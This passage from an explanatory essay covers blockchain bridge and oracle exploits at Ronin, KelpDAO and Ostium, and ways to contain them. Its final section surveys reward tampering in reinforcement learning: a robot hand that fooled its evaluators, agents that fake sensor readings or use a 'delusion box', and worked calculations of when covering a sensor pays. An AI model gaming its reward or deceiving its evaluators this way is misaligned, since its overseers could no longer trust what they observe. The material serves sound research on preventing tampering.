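A single forged message was enough because, 58 days earlier, CrossCurve had set the number of required confirmations to one for the sender that the attacker named. Agreement among several services should have been the last defence. The attacker took nearly a billion of CrossCurve's own EYWA tokens on Ethereum but could not sell them, because no market was deep enough. Early estimates put the loss at about $3 million. CrossCurve's list of stolen assets, which leaves out the EYWA tokens taken on Ethereum, comes to $1.4 million.

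Cantina suggests making the express entry point check with the gateway too, or letting only a trusted party use it. It also reports that the researcher Sujith Somraaj had described the problem to Axelar two years earlier. Axelar rejected the report because it considered the behaviour intended. Axelar was right in a narrow sense, since a developer who knew about the express entry point could have protected it. CrossCurve's developers protected the normal entry point but left the express one as they had inherited it. A similar fault affected another bridge, Verus, in 2026.

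Price feeds can fail in the same way. A contract that accepts outside price reports needs a verifier, code that checks whether a report is genuine. In July 2026, a flaw in an oracle's verifier let a false price reach the lending protocol Bonzo Lend. The price overstated a token's value by about twelve orders of magnitude, enough for a one-cent token to count as $10 billion of collateral.

The attackers of Mango Markets and Nostra had to create real trades or a real pool for the oracle to read. A forged report needs no market, so deeper pools and longer averages don't make it more expensive. A limit on how far one update may move the price is more useful here. It should have stopped a trillionfold jump, though it would not have repaired the verifier.

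### Comparing deposits with withdrawals

Each of these repairs closes one particular gap, which a bridge's developers have to find before an attacker does. In *Count of Monte Crypto*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) propose checking every transfer against a simple rule: the tokens that leave a bridge should equal the tokens that entered it, minus fees. At Wormhole, 120,000 ETH left on one side when nothing had entered on the other. The check doesn't depend on how a message was approved, so it requires no information about guardians or system accounts.

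Liu and colleagues applied this check to past transfers. They selected 12 attacks on 11 bridges between 2021 and 2023, each with a claimed loss of more than $1 million, and collected the bridges' deposits and withdrawals across 21 blockchains. Their program matched each withdrawal with its deposit, usually by an identifier that the bridge had copied from one to the other, and compared the amounts.

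The program flagged 2,873 of more than 10 million transfers, or about 0.03 per cent, including all 2,305 from the known attacks. Another 24 appear to come from two previously unreported attacks on the Anyswap bridge. The rest were transfers of worthless test tokens, apparent programming errors, and withdrawals that seemed to bypass the normal verification.

The program examined about 642,000 Wormhole transfers and raised three alerts. One was for the attack, and the other two were for small mismatches that were probably errors. It also examined 37,000 Nomad transfers and raised 962 alerts, all for thefts. The stolen money went to 561 addresses, the same number as in a separate public dataset. Two of the thefts were missing from Nomad's own list of 960.

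The researchers left out attacks that their method could not handle, so catching all 12 doesn't mean it would catch every attack on a bridge. The low number of false alarms is more informative, because it comes from millions of ordinary transfers. False alarms were also rare in a live test from October 2024 to June 2025, when Liu and colleagues monitored about 40 per cent of Wormhole's withdrawals. The system raised 103 alerts in some 202,000 transactions. Bugs in the researchers' own code or faulty data from RPC services caused all of these alerts. No attack happened in that time, so they could test detection only with three simulated attacks, all of which the system caught.

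An alert after the event can come too late. The monitoring system waits until a transaction can no longer be reversed, which takes around 12 minutes on Ethereum. An alert after 12 minutes could have limited the damage at Nomad if the company had been able to pause the bridge, but at Wormhole most of the ETH would already have been gone.

Liu and colleagues therefore also built a version that blocks unbalanced withdrawals. A separate party, the reporter, watches the deposits and lists the valid withdrawals in a contract on the receiving chain. Before the bridge pays, it checks this list and cancels the transaction if the withdrawal isn't there. Adding this to a copy of Wormhole required changing fewer than 40 lines of code and would cost users about a dollar more per withdrawal on Ethereum. In a test with the bridge's own security checks switched off, the modified bridge completed 97 legitimate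 transfers and rejected three malicious ones.

They argue that the reporter adds no new way to steal, because someone who corrupts it must still get a forged message past the bridge's original check. This is true as long as the original check stays in place. But the reporter can also stop honest withdrawals, for example by going offline, so the extra protection makes the bridge somewhat less reliable.

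The comparison can't detect several kinds of theft. Liu and colleagues exclude attacks in which someone tricks a user into sending tokens to the wrong address, since the bridge's deposits and withdrawals still match. They also exclude thefts that bypass the withdrawal function, as when an attacker with a stolen key moves tokens straight out of the bridge's wallet. Bridges that exchange one token for another during the transfer need extra rules, because the amounts on the two sides are supposed to differ. Price oracles can't use the comparison, since a price has no matching deposit.

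The comparison also depends on accurate deposit data. It would flag a withdrawal signed with stolen keys, as it did for both transactions in the Ronin theft. But at KelpDAO, an accounting program that read from the same altered RPC nodes as the attester would have found a matching deposit. To catch the forgery, it would have needed data from nodes the attackers did not control.

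## Ronin and KelpDAO, where the attesters were compromised or deceived

The contracts behind the Ronin and KelpDAO bridges verified signatures correctly, unlike the contracts at Wormhole and Nomad, whose checks were faulty. The signatures that released the money were genuine. In March 2022 an attacker gained the ability to sign as five of Ronin's nine attesters. In April 2026 attackers fed false data to KelpDAO's only attester without taking its keys, and it signed for a transfer that nobody had made.

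### Nine signers at Ronin

Ronin is a blockchain run by Sky Mavis, the company behind the game Axie Infinity. Its bridge to Ethereum relied on nine attesters, which Ronin calls validators. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the bridge accepted a deposit or withdrawal once five of the nine had signed. Sky Mavis ran four of them, so anyone who took over the company's systems would need only one more signature.

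The Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game, ran another validator. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had so many users that it asked the DAO to help it distribute free transactions. The DAO put Sky Mavis on a list of parties that could sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody took Sky Mavis off the list. The attacker got into Sky Mavis's systems, took control of its four validators, and obtained the DAO's signature through a server that Sky Mavis used for the free transactions. (Ronin's notice also refers to five stolen keys, but this route required only the DAO's signature, not its key.)

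On 23 March 2022 the attacker withdrew 173,600 ETH and 25.5 million USDC in two transactions, together worth more than half a billion dollars. Sky Mavis found out six days later, when a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ETH and couldn't. *Back to Building*, Ronin's account of the attack, admits that the company had no proper system for tracking large outflows. An alarm would have alerted the company sooner but probably would not have saved the money, since the attacker needed only two transactions to take it.

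The security of a five-of-nine rule depends on how independently the keys are held. Suppose, for illustration, that any organisation has a 1 per cent chance of a serious break-in each year. If nine unconnected organisations held one key each, the chance of losing five or more keys in the same year would be about 1 in 80 million. If one company held four keys and five others held one each, a thief would need to break into that company and any one of the others, and the chance would rise to about 1 in 2,000. If the company could also obtain a fifth signature, as was the case at Ronin by March 2022, a single break-in would be enough, and the chance would be 1 in 100.

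A week after the theft, Ronin named the small number of validators as the root cause. It planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. More validators help only if different people run them. If one company ran 10 of 21 validators and withdrawals required 11 signatures, a thief who compromised that company would need only one more signature, as happened with Sky Mavis.

Ronin also raised the threshold from five signatures to eight, so an attacker with the same five would have needed three more. Sky Mavis had originally chosen five because some validators kept falling behind the chain and could not sign. With eight of nine required, the bridge stops if two validators lag or if a company that runs four has an outage.

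The company replaced its four validators and planned to require human approval for very large withdrawals. It promised to repay users from a $150 million funding round and its own reserves.

### False data at KelpDAO

KelpDAO takes deposits of ETH, stakes them, and issues a token, rsETH, as a claim on them. Its bridge locked rsETH in a contract on Ethereum and released it when an attester reported that holders had destroyed their copies on another blockchain. KelpDAO used the messaging system LayerZero, and its only attester was LayerZero Labs, the company that develops the system.

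LayerZero Labs' attester got its data about events on other blockchains from RPC nodes, some run by the company and the rest by outside providers. LayerZero Labs reported on 18 May 2026 that attackers had altered the running software on two of its own nodes. The altered nodes sent the attester false data about the chain it was watching, while sending correct data to the company's monitoring tools.

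At 16:30 UTC on 18 April, the attackers started flooding the outside providers' servers with traffic to knock them offline. The attester's software then switched to the two altered nodes, which still worked. These nodes reported that someone had destroyed 116,500 copies of rsETH on the Unichain blockchain, and the attester signed a message confirming this. At 17:35 the contract on Ethereum released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million.

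Anyone with accurate data from both chains could see the forgery. According to Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)*, Unichain's counter recorded 307 messages sent on this route, but Ethereum accepted a message numbered 308. The contract on Ethereum could not read that counter, and its balance fell from 116,723 rsETH to 223.

The attester also signed a message for another 40,000 rsETH, but it failed because Kelp had frozen the recipient's address. According to yyctrader's *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*, Kelp counts two further forged transactions, worth more than $100 million in total. LayerZero Labs' report states that the attack compromised no other transactions, which can be true only if the report excludes those that never paid out.

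LayerZero's earlier *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the attack, describes attackers replacing the program files on the nodes, whereas the May report found that they had altered the program in memory. The statement also puts the start of the flood of traffic 50 minutes later than the May report does. It stresses that LayerZero gave staff only the access they needed, but the repairs listed in May include removing administrator-level powers over the RPC nodes from developers' accounts.

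Several protections worked but did not stop the attack. The signing keys stayed safe, and the contract correctly matched the signatures to its list of signers. The attester waited as usual before signing, but the altered nodes could report that an invented event was old enough to sign.

The monitoring failed because it queried the same nodes and received correct data. To detect the attack, it needed to compare the data the attester received with data from another source. LayerZero Labs is now developing such a comparison.

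The outside providers could have prevented the theft if the attester had used them differently. An attester with several data sources can use whichever ones respond (failover), or it can sign only when a set number of them return matching data. Failover keeps the bridge running when servers break down, but an attacker who cannot corrupt a source can knock it offline instead, which is usually much easier. If the attester had required matching data from an outside provider and refused to sign without it, the flood of traffic would have delayed users' transfers without releasing any funds.

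LayerZero Labs says its attester now requires agreement among sources with different providers, hosting environments and locations. This makes it easier for an attacker to stop the bridge, since disabling enough sources blocks every transfer, but the stricter requirement is worth that risk for a system that holds hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Who was responsible for the single attester

In its April statement, LayerZero blamed Kelp, the application's owner, for choosing to rely on one attester. LayerZero said it had consistently recommended that its partners use several, and had discussed this with Kelp. It also said its protocol had "functioned exactly as intended".

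Kelp answered on 20 April that a single attester was LayerZero's documented default. Unchained reported Kelp's claim that the two teams had shared a communications channel since January 2024 without LayerZero issuing a specific warning. In a longer reply in early May, Kelp said that the two companies had reviewed the setting in eight meetings over about two and a half years. The reply included screenshots that appear to show a LayerZero employee approving it. Kelp also cited public data on 2,665 active application contracts that used LayerZero. About 47 per cent required only one attester, 45 per cent required two, and about 5 per cent required three or more.

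On 8 May LayerZero changed its position. Its post (LayerZero, 2026) opened with an apology for its communication and called it a mistake to have let its attester act alone for high-value transactions, though it still maintained that developers should choose their own settings. "We didn't police what our DVN was securing," LayerZero wrote, using its term for an attester. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) called this a significant concession.

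The May report added, in LayerZero's favour, that Kelp had reduced the number of attesters its bridge required from two to one. Kelp responded that LayerZero had approved the configuration, according to The Defiant's *LayerZero's Incident Report Says Kelp Downgraded From 2-of-2 to 1-of-1 DVN*.

If the report is right about the reduction, Kelp can't say that it merely left a default in place. But LayerZero Labs could read the setting on a public blockchain, and it kept signing for a bridge that held nearly $300 million. The security company OpenZeppelin notes that LayerZero's documentation recommended at least two attesters while the default was one, so each side could cite LayerZero's material. The altered servers belonged to LayerZero Labs, and Kelp had no way to inspect them.

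LayerZero also argued that its design had contained the damage, because each application chooses its own attesters and only one, or 0.14 per cent of those on the network, lost money. That is a fair comparison with a bridge where every token depends on the same signers, but it is less reassuring given how common it was to rely on a single attester. Any other application that relied on LayerZero Labs alone for messages from the same chain was open to the same forgery while the nodes were returning false data.

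LayerZero Labs now refuses to sign for applications that have it as their only required attester, and in May it was changing its default settings to require at least three attesters. Application owners can still choose a single attester run by somebody else. The company also advises them to require several signers to change these settings, so that one stolen key can't weaken a bridge. Kelp moved rsETH to a bridge system run by Chainlink, and Solv, which issues a token backed by bitcoin, announced it would move more than $700 million there too.

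### Testing whether attesters are independent

A second attester would have stopped the theft from KelpDAO only if it had read the source chain through unaltered nodes. If it had relied on the same altered nodes as the first, it would also have signed, and the contract would have counted two genuine signatures.

Ahmadvand and colleagues propose checking whether a bridge's attesters share an organisation, an account with an infrastructure company, a provider of blockchain data, or the software they use to read the source chain. They grade the bridge by whichever of these its attesters share most. By this standard, nine attesters from nine companies are no better than one if they all buy their data from the same provider. Ronin's validators failed the check for a shared organisation.

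Outsiders can't easily tell whether attesters are independent. A blockchain shows the attesters' addresses but not who runs them or where their data comes from, so outsiders have to rely on what operators disclose. Providers may also depend on one another without the attesters' knowledge. Ahmadvand and colleagues don't count separate addresses as evidence of independence, and they treat independence as undetermined when they can't establish who the attesters are.

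LayerZero Labs is writing a second version of its attester software in another programming language and plans to require both versions to agree. This should protect against a bug in one version, but it does less against someone who gets into the company, since LayerZero Labs will run both.

### From the bridge into Aave

The attackers could not easily have sold $292 million of rsETH. Instead, they deposited 89,567 of the tokens, worth $221 million, as collateral on Aave and borrowed 82,650 WETH and 821 wstETH (both tokens that represent ETH), worth $193 million. ForkLog reports that Aave let users borrow up to 93 per cent of the value of their rsETH, presumably because Aave expected rsETH and ETH to rise and fall together. The largest of the attackers' accounts borrowed $121 million against $131 million of collateral.

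Unlike at Mango or Inverse, nobody had manipulated a price. Aave's oracle gave the normal value of rsETH, and the attackers' tokens were genuine originals that the bridge had released. That release left too few originals to back the copies on other blockchains. On 20 April, holders had 152,577 copies, but the contract on Ethereum held only 40,373 originals, so 112,204 copies were unbacked.

Kelp could decide who would bear this loss, and Aave's report calculates the results of two possibilities. If Kelp spread the loss over every rsETH token on every chain, each token would lose 112,204 / (629,689 + 112,204), or 15.1 per cent of its value. If Kelp left the loss with the holders of copies, each copy would keep 40,373 / 152,577, or 26.5 per cent of its value, and rsETH on Ethereum would lose nothing.

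If everyone shares the shortage, a lender with $93 outstanding against $100 of rsETH loses about $8. If only the copies bear it, a lender whose collateral is a copy loses $66.50. Aave estimated its total losses at $123.7 million in the first case and $230.1 million in the second. Sharing costs Aave less because every borrower has put up somewhat more collateral than the loan requires, and spreading the loss lets more of these margins absorb part of it. Leaving the loss with the copies would also have concentrated it in small markets. On the blockchain Mantle, it would have consumed 71 per cent of the WETH deposited with Aave.

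Aave stopped accepting rsETH at about 19:00 UTC, nearly an hour and a half after the theft. By then its other depositors were in trouble. Glassnode's *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze* found that the WETH available in Aave's main Ethereum market had fallen from $689 million to $1.5 million in two hours. The attackers had borrowed only about $122 million there, so other users must have taken out most of the rest. Slower depositors could not withdraw their ETH, even if they had never owned rsETH.

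At the oracle's usual price for rsETH, the attackers' loans had just enough collateral to avoid liquidation. Aave's token holders voted to change that price temporarily, liquidate the loans and then restore it, according to The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions*. Bartoletti and Lipparini had described the same manoeuvre as an attack on honest borrowers. Aave's voters used it openly against thieves, but the vote also shows that they can force any borrower into liquidation.

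A recovery fund called DeFi United raised more than $300 million, including 10,000 ETH from LayerZero, half as a gift and half as a loan to Aave. The Arbitrum blockchain's security council had frozen 30,766 ETH of the stolen money. Aave's *AL Development Update* (2026) reported at the end of May that users could withdraw ETH normally again, though rsETH was still frozen.

Aave later proposed to judge new collateral by its bridge, its issuer's security and its dependence on outside oracles, as well as by its price and trading volume. Checking the bridge would have mattered more here than any improvement to the price feed. By accepting KelpDAO's token as collateral, Aave had exposed its own depositors to the risk of KelpDAO's single attester, whether or not it knew this.

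### A false price at Ostium

Attackers can also corrupt a price feed off-chain. On 15 July 2026, Ostium, an exchange for perpetual contracts on Arbitrum, lost 23.75 million USDC from a vault in which investors take the other side of customers' trades. According to The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026), the company said someone had used unauthorised access to its off-chain systems to submit false bitcoin prices. The security company Halborn describes a trade that opened at a bitcoin price of $5,000 and closed at the market price of about $60,000.

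The attacker first tried this with a 100 USDC position and made about 898 USDC, then took 11.9 million in a main batch and the rest in six more rounds. Ostium says its monitoring detected the activity and prevented further withdrawals. It found no evidence of a flaw in its contracts.

Accounts differ on how the attacker got the false reports signed. Halborn reports that the attacker apparently had the oracle's private key, which would make this a smaller version of the Ronin attack. Ostium says only that the attacker had access to its systems, so the attacker may have held the key or may have got an honest signer to sign false figures, as at KelpDAO. The repair depends on which happened, because storing the key more securely would not stop an honest signer from signing false data.

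The limit on sudden price jumps that Bonzo Lend needed would have worked in either case. Such a limit has to be loose enough to accept real crashes, but a bitcoin price more than 90 per cent below the market was far outside any reasonable range. A smaller distortion, repeated many times, could still get through, as Harvest's attacker showed.

### How often the setup fails

Ahmadvand and colleagues' catalogue, published in November 2026, shows how common such failures are among bridges. Of its 72 incidents, 43 were code bugs. The other 29 were failures of setup, which the researchers call security posture, meaning who held the keys, how many had to sign, and where the signers got their data. All three researchers work for the Monad Foundation and built their tools to assess bridges that serve the Monad blockchain.

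Since the start of 2023, setup failures have accounted for 88 per cent of reported losses. KelpDAO contributes a lot to this figure, but without it the share is still 82 per cent. It falls to 75 per cent after subtracting the money that victims recovered. Some researchers would count faulty relay software outside the blockchain as a code bug, which would make the share 87 per cent.

Even so, code bugs have not become rare. The catalogue's yearly counts since 2023 add up to 25 code incidents and 20 setup failures, but the code incidents were much smaller on average. One possible reason is that large bridges have had their code audited many times and small ones have not, though the catalogue doesn't test this. Auditors do not normally check whether a company has left an old permission in place or relies on a single source of data.

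All 20 recent setup failures are of types that had already occurred by 2022. Besides stolen signing keys and forged events, the catalogue lists ten cases in which someone stole or misused an administrator's key, with losses of $176 million. In four of the seven cases whose timing is known, the theft came within an hour of a change such as a new owner or a new set of signers. At DIMO, a bridge attacked in 2025, the theft came 24 seconds after the change.

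Ahmadvand and colleagues also checked whether an outsider could have seen the weakness before each attack. In 21 of the 29 failures, an outsider could have seen it in the bridge's contracts, including KelpDAO's reliance on a single attester. In the other eight, it was off-chain, for example in relay software that accepted fake events or in keys that one operator stored together.

### Limiting the loss

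Since nobody can anticipate every failure, a bridge can also limit how much leaves before someone stops it. A rate limit works like an allowance. It starts at an amount C and refills at a rate r, and every withdrawal uses some of it up. If the bridge holds V and its operators need a time Δ to notice an attack and stop all withdrawals, then

loss ≤ min(V, C + rΔ).

The attacker can take the full allowance at once and then whatever refills until the stop, but never more than the bridge holds. Ahmadvand and colleagues use an allowance of $1 million that refills by $1 million a day, and a stop after one hour. The refill adds about $42,000 in that hour, so the loss is at most $1.04 million. With this limit, the thefts from Ronin and KelpDAO would each have cost $1.04 million.

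The table applies the formula to slower responses and larger allowances. Sky Mavis took six days to notice the theft from Ronin.

| Allowance and daily refill | Stop after 1 hour | Stop after 1 day | Stop after 6 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1.04 million | $2 million | $7 million |
| $5 million | $5.2 million | $10 million | $35 million |
| $20 million | $20.8 million | $40 million | $140 million |

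If a team stops the attack within an hour, nearly all of the loss is the initial allowance, so responding in ten minutes instead of sixty saves very little. Speed becomes important when the response takes days. Even with a six-day response, Ronin would have lost far less under any limit in the table.

The formula holds only if the limit covers every way out of the bridge. In 9 of the 36 code attacks to which the researchers applied the limit, the stolen money was in the wallets of users who had given the bridge's contracts permission to spend their tokens. A limit on ordinary transfers would not have counted those withdrawals. The formula also fails if the attacker can raise the limit, as the attackers at Drift did, because the bound is then V.

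Ahmadvand and colleagues therefore advise operators to keep the keys that stop a bridge separate from those that move assets, and to delay every important change by 48 hours. The stop can then cancel a malicious change before it takes effect, as it did in six of their simulated attacks.

The limit also delays honest users. The 5,000 ETH withdrawal that exposed the Ronin theft was worth roughly $16 million at the time. With a $1 million allowance, it would have taken more than two weeks, even if nobody else withdrew anything. An attacker could also use up the allowance by moving tokens back and forth to keep everyone else waiting. Human approval for large withdrawals, as Ronin planned, avoids the long wait but adds people an attacker can deceive.

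A limit in proportion to the bridge's size would be more practical. Ahmadvand and colleagues give their best grade to a bridge that caps daily outflows at 5 per cent of its backing or less. At KelpDAO, a 5 per cent cap would have been about $14.6 million, which is fourteen times the loss in their model but a twentieth of the actual loss.

### The modelled savings

To estimate how much these controls would have saved overall, the researchers modelled each attack and replayed it with different defences. With only the rate limit and the emergency stop, total losses fall from $3.52 billion to $123 million, a 28.6-fold reduction. Their headline figure is a 105-fold reduction, to $33 million. For that figure, they applied all their controls, including independent signers, checks on the signers' data and delays on changes, to the 29 failures of setup, but only the rate limit, the stop and the delay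 to the code attacks.

In the model, the full controls completely stop 28 of the 29 setup failures. (The exception is Celer, where attackers hijacked a website and users sent them money directly.) Almost all of the remaining $33 million therefore comes from 36 code attacks that take up to $1.04 million each. The second figure depends heavily on the size of that allowance and on the assumption that somebody stops the bridge within an hour. If the stop takes a day, the reduction falls to 59-fold. If the allowance is also raised to $5 million, the reduction falls to 18-fold, leaving losses of nearly $200 million.

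The model also assumes that each control works as intended and that attackers would not have changed their behavior in response. A thief who knew about the limit might take small amounts for weeks, hoping nobody noticed. The researchers acknowledge that they tested their rules on the same attacks they derived them from, so the test shows that the rules describe past failures but not that they predict new ones. The 28.6-fold figure is easier to believe because it doesn't require judging which safeguard would have stopped which attacker, but it depends on the same allowance and the same hour.

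The catalogue also leaves out bridges that nobody has robbed, so it can't show how much a weak setting raises the risk. According to Kelp's figures, a warning about single attesters would have applied to about 1,250 application contracts on LayerZero, and the attackers in April took money from one of them.

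## Rewards read from cameras and other sensors

People attacked bridges and oracles for money, but an agent can learn during training to exploit a misleading input without intending to, as a simulated robot hand did in 2017.

### The robot hand

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train agents on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write as a formula. The agent starts by acting at random. From time to time, a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The system fits a reward function to these choices and trains the agent to increase the predicted reward. It selects more pairs of clips for which its prediction of the person's choice is least certain. About 900 choices, which took one person less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

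OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes another robot, which was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it put its hand between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This tricked the evaluators, and their choices trained the reward function to reward the pose. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

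The sensors worked, and nobody had altered them. The evaluators answered honestly, and the reward function reflected their answers. But a hand in front of an object can look the same in the camera's flat picture as a hand around it, so the evaluators drew a false conclusion from a genuine picture. A tamper-proof camera would not have prevented this. KelpDAO's attester also honestly reported a false conclusion, but it had received forged data.

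### Changing the rule or changing its inputs

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish the intended reward, which an agent should get for what it achieves, from the observed reward, which it receives. They describe two ways an agent can raise its observed reward without raising the intended reward. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the rule that computes the reward, or the feedback that trains this rule. In reward-input tampering, the agent alters the inputs to the rule but not the rule itself. A hypothetical example is a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, and then stops driving.

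They illustrate both with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The agent should earn a point for each diamond in a goal area and lose one for each rock. In the first version, the agent can change these point values by standing on certain squares. An ordinary agent does best by making rocks and diamonds both worth +1 and collecting both. In the second version, the point values are fixed, but the reward is calculated from a view of only four squares near the agent. The agent can add fake diamonds to this view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling all four squares with fakes and walking to the goal area.

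In the intended causal chain, the action changes the state of the world, which changes the observation, which changes the reward. An agent raises its reward this way when it pushes a real diamond into the goal area. In the second version of the grid, the agent can also change how the observation depends on the world. The changed observation then raises the reward, even though the real diamonds haven't moved.

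The second path gives the agent a reason to tamper if the agent can change the observation in this way and the change increases its reward. Without such a path, the agent has no such reason. But a path alone isn't enough, since covering a lens might produce a black picture that earns nothing. Everitt and colleagues therefore use their diagrams only to rule out reasons for tampering.

If an agent steers by the same camera that determines its reward, it loses useful information when it tampers with that camera. Using a separate camera for the reward removes this drawback, so the agent has more reason to tamper if it can reach that camera.

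Whether an action counts as tampering depends on what the designers intended. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, and that is normally fine. Everitt and colleagues would count holding a picture in front of the lens as tampering, even though the camera still accurately shows what is in front of it. The robot hand is a borderline case because it blocked the view, much as a picture would, but the view had been ambiguous from the start. Everitt and colleagues use the term "gaming" for exploiting an error that a reward function already contains. That term seems to fit the robot hand better, since the remedy was to give the evaluators more information rather than to protect the camera.

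### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau considered an extreme case in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), in which an agent can program a "delusion box" between itself and the world to replace any observation with any other. They asked which of four idealised agents with unlimited computing power would use the box.

The reinforcement-learning agent would set the box to show 1 forever, because its reward, a number from 0 to 1, arrives as part of the observation. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than P per step, and not using it is worth less than Pr + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. That threshold is two thirds if the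 agent expects an average reward of 0.5, and 91 per cent if it expects 0.9, because an agent that is already doing well has less to gain.

An agent whose goal is defined by its observations would use the box to produce observations that show the goal has been achieved. An agent that tries to predict its observations would use the box to make them trivially predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would not use the box constantly, because it learns nothing from observations it has programmed itself.

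Ring and Orseau argue for most of these results rather than proving them rigorously. The results also depend heavily on the agent having nothing to lose. If the outside world can rewrite the agent's code, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves, under certain conditions, like one whose only task is to survive, because once the box guarantees a perfect reward, a change to its code is the only remaining threat.

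### Covering a dirt sensor

Real sensors take some effort to change, and a small calculation shows how much is enough to deter an agent. Suppose a cleaning robot earns one point for every minute that a sensor reports a clean floor. Cleaning the room takes 10 minutes, and no new dirt arrives. Covering the sensor takes one minute and makes it always report a clean floor.

Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. Here a point received n minutes from now counts as γⁿ, with γ = 0.9. A robot that earns one point every minute from minute k onward has a discounted return of γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + … = γᵏ/(1 − γ). Cleaning starts earning points at minute 10, so its return is 0.9¹⁰/0.1, or about 3.49. Covering the sensor starts earning them at minute 1, so its return is 0.9/0.1, or 9.

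| Arrangement | Plan | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Any of those below | Clean the room | 3.49 |
| One sensor | Cover it | 9.00 |
| One sensor, and covering it costs 6 points | Cover it | 3.00 |
| Two sensors that must agree, one minute each to cover | Cover both | 8.10 |
| Two sensors that must agree, the second takes 12 minutes to cover | Cover both | 2.54 |
| As above, but each sensor pays half a point by itself | Cover the first, then clean | 6.07 |

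An immediate loss of more than 5.51 points for covering the sensor makes cleaning the better plan. Covering the sensor gains the robot only the reward for the nine minutes it would otherwise spend cleaning, so a loss of more than 9 points is enough at any discount rate. If the loss is a penalty, though, something has to detect that the sensor is covered. With a detector that works half the time, the required penalty doubles from 5.51 points to just over 11, and the robot may be able to cover the detector too.

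A second sensor helps only if it is hard to cover. The robot loses very little by covering both sensors if each takes a minute to cover, but cleaning is quicker if the second takes 12 minutes. A second sensor also adds nothing if one cloth can cover both.

The rule for combining the readings also affects what the robot learns. If each sensor separately adds half a point to the reward, the robot does best by covering the easy one first and then cleaning the room. It does the job but also learns to tamper, and someone who inspected only the clean floor would not notice.

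### Rewarding the estimated state of the world

One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Bill Hibbard, is to base the reward on the agent's own estimate of the current state, not on its latest observation. An agent that plans ahead often has a predictive model that makes this estimate from past observations and actions. The robot saw dirt before it covered the sensor, and nothing it has done since would have removed the dirt. It should still estimate that the floor is dirty, so covering the sensor earns it nothing and cleaning becomes the best plan.

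This works only if the reward function interprets the estimate correctly. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would reward a dirty floor if used with the second. The agent must also have no incentive to change its predictive model. Everitt and colleagues remove this incentive by having the agent plan as if its current model would stay in use.

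The hardest condition to meet may be that observations must sometimes show the true state. A model that learns to predict observations has to keep track of the dirt only if the dirt might be visible again. If the cover can never come off, the model can predict "clean" forever without representing the floor. In the grid, the remedy works because the agent can clear the fake diamonds from its view.

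Everitt and colleagues also consider a reward that depends on the entire history of actions and observations. In principle, it could be given only to an agent that had followed the right steps, but a designer who knew those steps could usually program them directly. They left practical algorithms based on these principles to later work.

### Separating the action from the question

*Decoupled approval* leaves the sensor open to tampering but changes which action the feedback applies to. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) start with a supervisor who scores an action's overall value, including its later consequences, so training can favour the highest-scoring action without adding up future rewards. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about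 the other, and training reinforces or discourages only the action it asked about.

Suppose the supervisor gives cleaning a score of 1 and covering the sensor a score of −1, and that covering the sensor adds 10 to the next score. If the agent asks about the action it takes, cleaning scores 1 and covering scores 9, so it learns to cover the sensor. With decoupling, the agent asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes, so covering the sensor adds 10 points whichever action it asked about. If it covers the sensor with probability p, the average score is 1 + 10p for cleaning and −1 + 10p for covering, so cleaning stays 2 points ahead.

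Uesato and colleagues proved that this kind of corruption cancels out of the average update in a standard training method. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every score at a given moment, so it fails if tampering raises the scores of some answers more than others. If covering the sensor adds 10 points only to scores for questions about covering it, that action scores −1 + 10p on average and beats cleaning once p exceeds 0.2. A supervisor whom the agent had persuaded to approve of covering sensors would produce this pattern. If tampering replaces every score with the same number, the agent learns nothing.

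*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) is a simulated 3D world designed for studying tampering. Most simulators send the reward through a channel the agent can't alter. In REALab, the feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push, carry or throw. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts all later ones.

The agent had to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then stand on a sensor to open a door and take a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampered if the feedback the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The table gives averages over two training runs, with 5,000 test episodes.

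| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

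The ordinary agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The agent with secure rewards disturbed the blocks in 6 per cent of episodes, although it gained nothing by doing so. Compared with that rate, the better decoupled agent tampered no more often than would be expected by accident.

Most of the improvement came from approval alone, before decoupling. An agent that maximises only the next score has no reason to cross the room to tamper later. Instead, it collected apples until it happened to come near a block, then picked up the block. Decoupling removed much of this opportunistic tampering. Uesato and colleagues warn that approval alone may help less in other tasks, where a single action can do more.

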